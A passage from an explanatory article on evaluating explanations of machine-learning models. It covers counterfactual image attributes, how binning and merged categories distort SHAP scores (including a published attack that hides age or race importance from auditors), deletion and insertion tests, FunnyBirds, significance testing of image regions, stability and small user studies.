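| Young or old face | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 58.2% | 91.2% |
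| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Retinal disease or none | 0% | 100% |

Training with the classifier mattered most for subtle differences. On the retinal scans, the generator trained without it produced only images that looked healthy. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was rarely enough to flip the classifier's decision, but changing 40 flipped 94% of the decisions. Some changes worked only in combination. For one leaf, changing any one of three attributes had a small effect, but changing all three flipped the decision.

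A flipped decision shows that the attributes together are enough to change the output, but not that each one is a single property people would recognise. To test this, the researchers asked people which of two animations changed the same attribute as a pair of examples. Participants were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Factors that change together

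A latent factor may change several properties of an image at once. De Mijolla and colleagues explained a rule that detects whether a handwritten digit contains a closed hole, and found that the factor for stroke thickness also changed the size of the hole. They describe the rule's sensitivity to thickness as expected, because a thick stroke can close a hole. But they warn that mixing thickness with hole size can slightly corrupt the explanation.

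Both views are reasonable because they hold different things fixed. Someone who wants to know what happens when people write with a thicker pen should let the hole shrink. But if the hole must stay the same size, thickness has no effect, since the rule only detects holes.

The problem is more serious for faces. Suppose a classifier predicts age only from whether a person wears glasses, and a generator adds glasses whenever it makes a face older. The age factor then gets a high score, although the classifier does not use wrinkles or grey hair. A generator with a separate factor for glasses would reveal that the classifier relies on them. StylEx found such an attribute. Every participant who described the most important attribute for its age classifier used the word "glasses".

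Changing an attribute can also change details of the input that people don't notice. De Mijolla and colleagues explained a network trained to predict whether people had labelled a celebrity's photograph as attractive. For one man, changing the attribute "young" hardly altered the picture visibly but considerably changed the prediction. They conclude that the network uses this pattern, because its output also changed over a series of edited images. But the same generator produced those images, so the network may have responded to faint traces of the editing instead of signs of age.

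Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, can also make such edits. Better image quality alone wouldn't solve the problem, because an edit that makes a face look older may also add glasses, even if the result is perfectly realistic.

### Binned ages and merged categories

Tables have the same problem when someone replaces a column with a function of it. "Under 50" is a function of age that has the same value for a 30-year-old and a 49-year-old. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied how such changes affect SHAP scores. They used boosted trees and US census survey data from Virginia to predict whether 46,144 people earned more than $50,000 and whether 25,524 people had public health insurance.

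In one set of experiments, researchers divided age into bins, trained a new model on the binned data and compared the scores. For some individuals in the income data, age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of scores. The ranking has that many places, even though there are only eight inputs, because each category of a categorical input has its own column. When age had been the most important input, it often fell by three to five places. On average, age appeared less important when there were fewer bins.

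These results don't isolate the effect of the explanation method, because the models changed too. A model that receives only age bins has less information about age, so a lower score may be accurate.

The researchers also designed an attack that a dishonest lender could use. An optimisation algorithm chose the bin boundaries that made age look as unimportant as possible, while keeping the explanations at least as faithful as those for equal-width bins. An explanation counted as faithful if its scores added up to the model's original decision. With two to seven bins, 89% to 95% of explanations were faithful on the income data, and 94% to 97% on the insurance data. For race, the researchers merged categories instead. Putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero on the insurance data, and at least 98% of explanations were still faithful.

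The paper describes the attack inconsistently. According to one passage, the researchers trained the model on the original ages and kept it fixed, but according to another, they always trained it on the binned ages. Only an attack on a fixed model would show that the lender can hide what the model does without changing it.

A calculation shows how this could work with a fixed model. Hwang and colleagues describe four loan applicants aged 30, 40, 40 and 50. Suppose the model subtracts 1 from the score of anyone under 35, and the effects of age and education add up. For Ann, who is 30, age contributes −1, compared with an average of −0.25, so her Shapley value for age is −0.75. If all applicants under 50 are put in one bin and their ages are replaced with the bin's median, 40, the model no longer subtracts anything for any of the four, and Ann's Shapley value for age is 0.

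If her education contributes −0.5, her scores add up to −1.25 before binning and −0.5 afterwards. Both totals are negative, so both explanations match the decision to reject her and count as faithful, even though the binned one no longer shows the larger of the two reasons for the rejection. The measure of faithfulness depends only on matching the decision, so it can miss a large change in the score.

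The danger is greatest if an auditor receives only the processed data, as in the scenario Hwang and colleagues consider. The lender could even choose the bins to protect itself against the people most likely to complain. The income model wrongly placed some people in the lower category. Among those for whom age had been the most important input, age looked unimportant particularly often with four or seven bins.

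### Scoring all encodings as one group

Part of the problem comes from spreading one input over several columns. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a table with one column for "smoker" and another for "non-smoker", where an explanation could credit either column or both. For race, they add up the scores of all its columns, but the total can still depend on how the model uses those columns.

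Suppose a model outputs 1 for smokers who have worked with asbestos and 0 for everyone else. One version multiplies the smoker column by the asbestos column, and a second version also multiplies by one minus the non-smoker column. The two versions agree for every real person, but their Shapley values can differ. If we explain the output for a smoker who has worked with asbestos, using a non-smoker who hasn't as the baseline, the Shapley values of the smoker and non-smoker columns add up to 1/2 in the first version and 2/3 in the second.

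Treating both columns as a single player gives 1/2 for both versions. It also avoids testing the model on people who are both smokers and non-smokers. This extends the rule Gelman and Pardoe use for regressions that an input must change everywhere it appears.

Grouping can't restore information that the encoding removed. No combination of columns can show how the model treats a 30-year-old if age is recorded only as "under 50", or how it treats Black applicants if they share a category with White applicants. The auditor therefore needs the original data and the whole procedure that turns it into a prediction, including the binning.

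With these, the auditor can change an original input and recalculate columns such as age times sex, as in the earlier regression. But the auditor still needs one of the three rules to answer a question about a calculated quantity itself. For a person 1.75 metres tall, raising body mass index from 25 to 26 could mean gaining about 3 kilograms or shrinking by more than 3 centimetres.

Sometimes the right grouping depends on the question. Gelman and Pardoe describe an experiment in which some people get no treatment and others get a dose between 10 and 20. A regression might have one column for whether a person was treated and another for the dose. If the two columns are grouped as one input, with a dose of 0 for untreated people, the result includes the effect of being treated at all. If the question is whether a higher dose works better than a lower one, the comparison should include only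 treated people and change only the dose.

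## How can an explanation by groups be tested?

A test can measure an explanation's fidelity to the model, its stability under small changes, or its usefulness to a person. An explanation can do well on one and fail on the others. A method that highlights the centre of every image is perfectly stable, but its explanations contain no information about the model. A list of 1,000 overlapping groups may describe a model exactly and still be useless to a doctor.

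### Insertion and deletion

Insertion and deletion tests are widely used to check fidelity. For an explanation by groups, the deletion test has four steps:

1. Rank the groups by their scores.
2. Replace the pixels of the highest-scoring group, for example with black, and run the model.
3. Replace the next group as well, and continue until nothing is left of the image.
4. Plot the output against the share of pixels removed and compute the area under the curve.

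The deletion test removes the highest-scoring groups from an image first and plots the model's output as they are removed. If the ranking is right, the output falls quickly, so a small area under the curve is good. The insertion test starts from a blank image and adds the highest-scoring groups first, so the output should rise quickly and a large area is good.

Suppose an image has four regions of equal size: two ears, the body and the background. Each model below outputs 1 for the full image and 0 for a blank one. The table shows the areas for a perfect ranking, with the points of the curve joined by straight lines.

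| Model | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Uses only one ear | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Needs both ears | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| Needs either ear | 0.375 | 0.875 |
| Averages all four regions | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No explanation could improve on these scores, so the differences come entirely from the models. You and colleagues point out that deletion favours models that use few features, however faithful the explanation is. In their comparison of self-explaining networks, XDNN had the second-best deletion score, although it misclassified 87% of the photographs. Insertion and deletion scores are therefore best used to compare explanations of the same model.

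The step size also affects the scores. If we removed or added two regions at a time, the first three models would all score 0.25 for deletion and 0.75 for insertion, and the test could no longer distinguish them. You et al. changed 10% of the image at a time and report that smaller steps and other replacement values gave consistent results.

The way a deletion test replaces removed inputs can favour one explanation method over another. If LIME scores image regions by painting them black and the test does the same, LIME has an advantage over a method that fills them with generated content. Repeating the test with several replacements makes the comparison fairer.

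Some researchers combine the two tests by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score. Kasmi and colleagues call this difference "faithfulness" in their study of wavelet attributions. In their audio results, it places their two methods in the middle of the ranking, which hides the fact that they came first on insertion and last on deletion. Some of the published differences also don't match the scores they come from. For WAM-IG on images, the paper gives 0.370, but 0.447 − 0.049 is 0.398.

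Small differences between methods may be due to the choice of images. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) therefore reports confidence intervals for a test that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first, in which higher results are better. On one vision transformer, integrated gradients scored 83.1 (interval 82.1 to 83.9). The paper's own method, which searches for a mask that preserves the output, scored 80.2, and two older mask methods scored 76.2 and 70.4. On a second transformer, integrated gradients scored 85.6 and the new method 85.1, with overlapping intervals. So searching for a mask doesn't guarantee a better result than scoring single pixels, at least on this test.

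### Random groups of the same size

Removing a large group usually changes the output more than removing a small one because the large group contains more pixels. For example, take a white image of 10,000 pixels and a model that returns 0.8 times the mean brightness of the whole image plus 0.2 times the mean brightness of an ear with 100 pixels. Removing a pixel turns it black.

| Group | Pixels | Effect of removing it | Average effect of random groups of that size |
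|---|---|---|---|
| Ear | 100 | 0.208 | 0.01 |
| Part of the background | 6,000 | 0.48 | 0.60 |

The background has a larger effect than the ear, but a random group of 6,000 pixels would have an even larger effect. The ear has about 21 times the effect of a random group of its size.

To make this comparison for a real model, one draws many random groups of the same size as the group of interest, removes each one from the original image, and counts how many change the output at least as much as the group of interest does. If none of 99 random groups changes the output that much, the group of interest ranks first out of 100. The nine cells of the dog photograph did not need this correction because they were all the same size.

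The random groups should also have a similar shape to the group being tested. Scattered pixels are a poor match for a connected region, because removing them leaves most of an object recognisable and creates different artefacts from those of a single hole. It is better to move the group's outline to random positions, or to combine random superpixels until they cover the same area.

Comparing a group with random groups of the same size shows whether it matters more than its size would suggest. If removing any fifth of an image destroys the prediction, no group of that size will stand out, even though they all have large effects. Both the raw effect and the comparison are therefore worth reporting. Having a larger effect than random groups is also a low standard, since many regions that overlap the object would meet it.

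### Functions and images with known answers

Researchers can test a method on a function they wrote, because they know which inputs it combines. In x₁x₂ + x₂x₃, the interacting groups are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, so a method that reports {1, 3} is wrong. The correct scores are less clear. Leave-one-out scores and Shapley values can differ, as they do for max(x₁, x₂), and both can be right by their own definitions. A benchmark that counts only one of them as correct also tests whether a method uses the benchmark's definition of importance.

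Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) apply this approach to images in *FunnyBirds*. They drew 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. Because they generated the images, they can draw the same bird without its beak instead of painting over the beak. They also trained the networks on birds with missing parts, so that the test images are similar to the training images.

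For a heat map, Hesse and colleagues add up the scores within each part and call a part important if its share of the total exceeds a threshold. They then run several checks:

- Preservation: if only the important parts remain, the prediction should stay the same.
- Deletion: if the important parts are removed, the prediction should change.
- Distractibility: the explanation shouldn't select parts or background objects whose removal lowers the output by less than 5%.
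- Single deletion: the ranking of the parts' scores should match the ranking of the drops in output when each part is removed alone.

The distractibility check is necessary because an explanation that selects everything would pass the first two checks. This check has half the weight in the benchmark's completeness score, so an explanation that selects everything, including the background, gets about 0.5, as does one that selects nothing. For single deletion, random scores also get 0.5 on average. A result of 0.6 on either measure is therefore only about 0.1 better than that of an uninformative explanation.

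Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. LIME, which scores superpixels, was about as good as integrated gradients at finding the important parts but worse at ranking them. Grad-CAM and RISE, which produce coarse maps, tended to miss parts, possibly because the parts are small. BagNet, a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, had the highest overall score. The methods ranked differently on different networks, and all of them did poorly at single deletion.

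This weakness may partly lie in the test. If a network can recognise a species from its beak and tail or from its feet and wings, removing any one part may barely change the output. A method that credits all four parts would then score poorly, although its explanation is reasonable. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one part at a time treats the parts as if the model processed each one separately. They also recommend using the benchmark alongside tests on natural images, because cartoon birds are much simpler than photographs.

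### What can a significance test claim?

In *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019), a region of an image is important if the model's output is unusually high compared with its output when plausible content replaces the region. One of the paper's tests fills the region K times and calculates

p = (1 + number of filled images with an output at least as high as the original) / (K + 1)

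If none of 99 filled images reaches the original output, p is 0.01, whether the output fell by 0.9 or by 0.001 each time. A small p-value therefore doesn't show that a region has a large effect.

Testing many regions produces some false positives by chance. Burns and colleagues limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected regions. For five regions and a limit of 20%, a standard procedure can select a single region only if its p-value is at most 0.04, which requires at least 24 filled images.

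A faster version fills each region only once. If a region is unimportant, the new content should raise the output as often as it lowers it, so the number of large increases estimates how many large drops are due to chance. Suppose filling lowers the output by at least 2 for 12 regions and raises it by at least 2 for one region. The estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 1)/12, or 17%, so all 12 regions pass a limit of 20%.

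Burns and colleagues checked both tests on functions whose important inputs were known, with a 20% limit on the false discovery rate. In the "pairs" model, the output depends on 50 pairs of inputs, and a pair contributes only if both values are large. The neural network learned to add up the absolute values of 25 inputs. Each table cell gives the false discovery rate, then the share of important inputs found.

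| Model and inputs | Many fillings | One filling |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, independent | 0.2% / 39% | 0.6% / 84% |
| Pairs, correlated | 0% / 0% | 7% / 3% |
| Neural network, independent | 14% / 98% | 21% / 96% |
| Neural network, correlated | 13% / 72% | 14% / 61% |

The false discovery rate stayed below or very close to the limit, which a test could also achieve by finding nothing. In most settings, the tests found more of the important inputs than LIME and SHAP did. This comparison favours the tests, because the answer key used the same replacement distribution as they did.

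They then applied the faster test to an image classifier, using a generative model to fill boxes in 50 photographs. The test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn boxes and 50 of 169 boxes chosen by an object detector. The limit was again 20%, but when images contain several boxes, the paper's theorem guarantees only a bound equal to the limit multiplied by the largest number of boxes in any image. With 222 hand-drawn boxes in 50 images, at least one image had at least five, so the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing. The actual rate may still be low, as it was in the simulations.

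The result also depends on the quality of the filling. In a photograph of an airship, replacing the airship lowered the probability of the correct class from 97% to 5%. Replacing a piece of empty sky lowered it to 81%, and the test selected the sky too. The filled sky looked unrealistic, so the drop to 81% was probably an artefact.

In another photograph, with two impalas, the test selected the one on the right and LIME selected the one on the left. Replacing the left impala barely changed the output, which Burns and colleagues take as a sign that the model didn't use it. But LIME hides many regions at once, and the left impala could matter when the right one is hidden, so the two methods may be measuring different things.

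In *SHAP-XRT*, Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022) make this dependence on context explicit by testing whether showing input j, in addition to a set C of visible inputs, changes the distribution of the model's output. They use conditional replacement for all hidden inputs. They prove that, for binary classification, the contributions averaged in a Shapley value give upper and lower bounds on the expected p-values of these tests. An input can have a contribution of zero and still change the output's distribution. For example, showing a region might change the output from always 0.5 to either 0 or 1 with equal probability, which leaves the average unchanged.

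Conditional replacement also limits what the test can show about the model. In the earlier example of two matching patches, showing B also reveals A, so with enough samples B would test as significant even though the model ignores B.

*I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) tests named concepts, such as "stripes", instead of regions. It measures how strongly a concept is present in the network's internal representation of an image, then tests whether the prediction depends on it. The result can change when other concepts are taken into account. For example, "stick" may help to predict "dog" by itself but add nothing once "tail" and "paws" are known. The test works like a series of bets against the hypothesis that the concept is irrelevant. It starts with a wealth of 1 and, for a 5% error rate, rejects the hypothesis if the wealth reaches 20. Concepts whose tests reach 20 sooner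 rank higher.

A p-value also needs correcting when the same data are used to choose a region and to test it. If we tested 100 independent regions of pure noise at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant result would be 99.4%, so testing only the most striking region would be misleading. Selective inference makes this correction. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) gives examples where the uncorrected p-values are far too small.

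*Statistical Testing for Multiple Instance Learning via Selective Inference* (2026) applies the correction to patches of pathology slides that a network's attention had selected. The test found a significant difference from a reference patch in 3.7% of 297 patches from normal slides and 57% of 1,962 patches from tumour slides. With a Bonferroni correction, which is simpler and stricter, the figures were 0% and 11.7%.

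These results concern the tissue in the patches, and a patch can differ from the reference without affecting the diagnosis. The example tests in the software package *si4onnx* (2025) have the same limitation, since they compare a region's average pixel value with that of the background, the surrounding pixels or a reference image. Testing whether the model uses the region still requires changing the region and running the model.

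### Stability

Burns and colleagues tested stability by shifting the automatically chosen boxes by one pixel horizontally and vertically and rerunning their test. On average, the number of boxes in both selections divided by the number in either was 0.749, so two selections of 50 boxes each would share about 43. Part of the instability may come from the filling, since each shifted box received new content.

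Singh and colleagues used adversarial attacks to test agglomerative contextual decomposition, the method that builds a hierarchy of regions. They ranked the pixels of handwritten digits by when each joined the hierarchy. Across five attacks, the correlation between the rankings before and after the attack ranged from 0.59 to 0.76. When they built the hierarchy by removing regions instead, the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.26.

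They conclude that their hierarchy captures fundamental features of the image and mostly ignores noise. But an adversarial attack changes the network's prediction, so a faithful explanation may need to change too. If the prediction changes from zero to six, an explanation that stays the same could be missing the reason for the change. An explanation's stability is easier to interpret when the model's output also stays nearly the same.

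### Do groups help people?

An explanation is useful for a particular question about a model if it helps people answer that question correctly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) treats answering a question as choosing between two hypotheses, such as whether or not the model's output increases with an input, using only the attributions for one example.

Singh and colleagues studied a decision of this kind with eleven graduate students who had all taken a class in machine learning. The students had to identify the more accurate of two models from explanations of their predictions. One model was a trained network and the other was a copy with some of its weights shuffled. Shuffling reduced the accuracy on photographs from 42.8% to 32.3%. Each question included one example that only the trained network got right and one that only the copy got right, so the students couldn't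 choose the model with more correct answers.

The study compared the hierarchy with contextual decomposition without a hierarchy, integrated gradients, and occlusion, which removes parts of the input. Each student made 36 comparisons, three for each of the four methods on each kind of data (film reviews, handwritten digits and photographs).

- On film reviews, only the two versions of contextual decomposition beat guessing. The hierarchy did significantly better than integrated gradients and occlusion, but not significantly better than the version without a hierarchy.
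- On digits, the hierarchy did about as well as the other methods.
- On photographs, only the hierarchy beat guessing, but its advantage over the other methods was not significant, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.15.

The study was too small to detect modest differences. It collected only 33 answers for each method on each dataset, so someone guessing at random could easily score anywhere from 33% to 67%. The non-significant results therefore don't show that the methods are equally useful.

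In a second task, the students ranked the four methods by how much each made them trust the better model, based on three correct predictions from each dataset. The hierarchy ranked significantly higher than every other method on reviews and photographs, with p-values below 0.005. On digits, it ranked significantly higher than occlusion only. In the survey, a rank of 1 meant the most trustworthy, but the paper treats higher ranks as better, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.

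More trust in a model is helpful only if the model is reliable. Every prediction in this task was correct, so the study doesn't show whether the hierarchy would also make people trust wrong predictions. A better test would include both correct and wrong predictions and measure whether people can tell them apart.

Some explanations can be shown to fail without testing them on users. ProtoPNet explains a classification by matching a patch of the image to a similar patch from a training image. Hesse and colleagues examined 1,000 such matches on their cartoon birds, and in only 510 did both patches contain the same bird part, such as a beak. About 26% of the patches from the test images contained no part of the bird. They assume that people wouldn't consider a beak similar to a wing, and note that an earlier study with human participants also found ProtoPNet's matches unconvincing.
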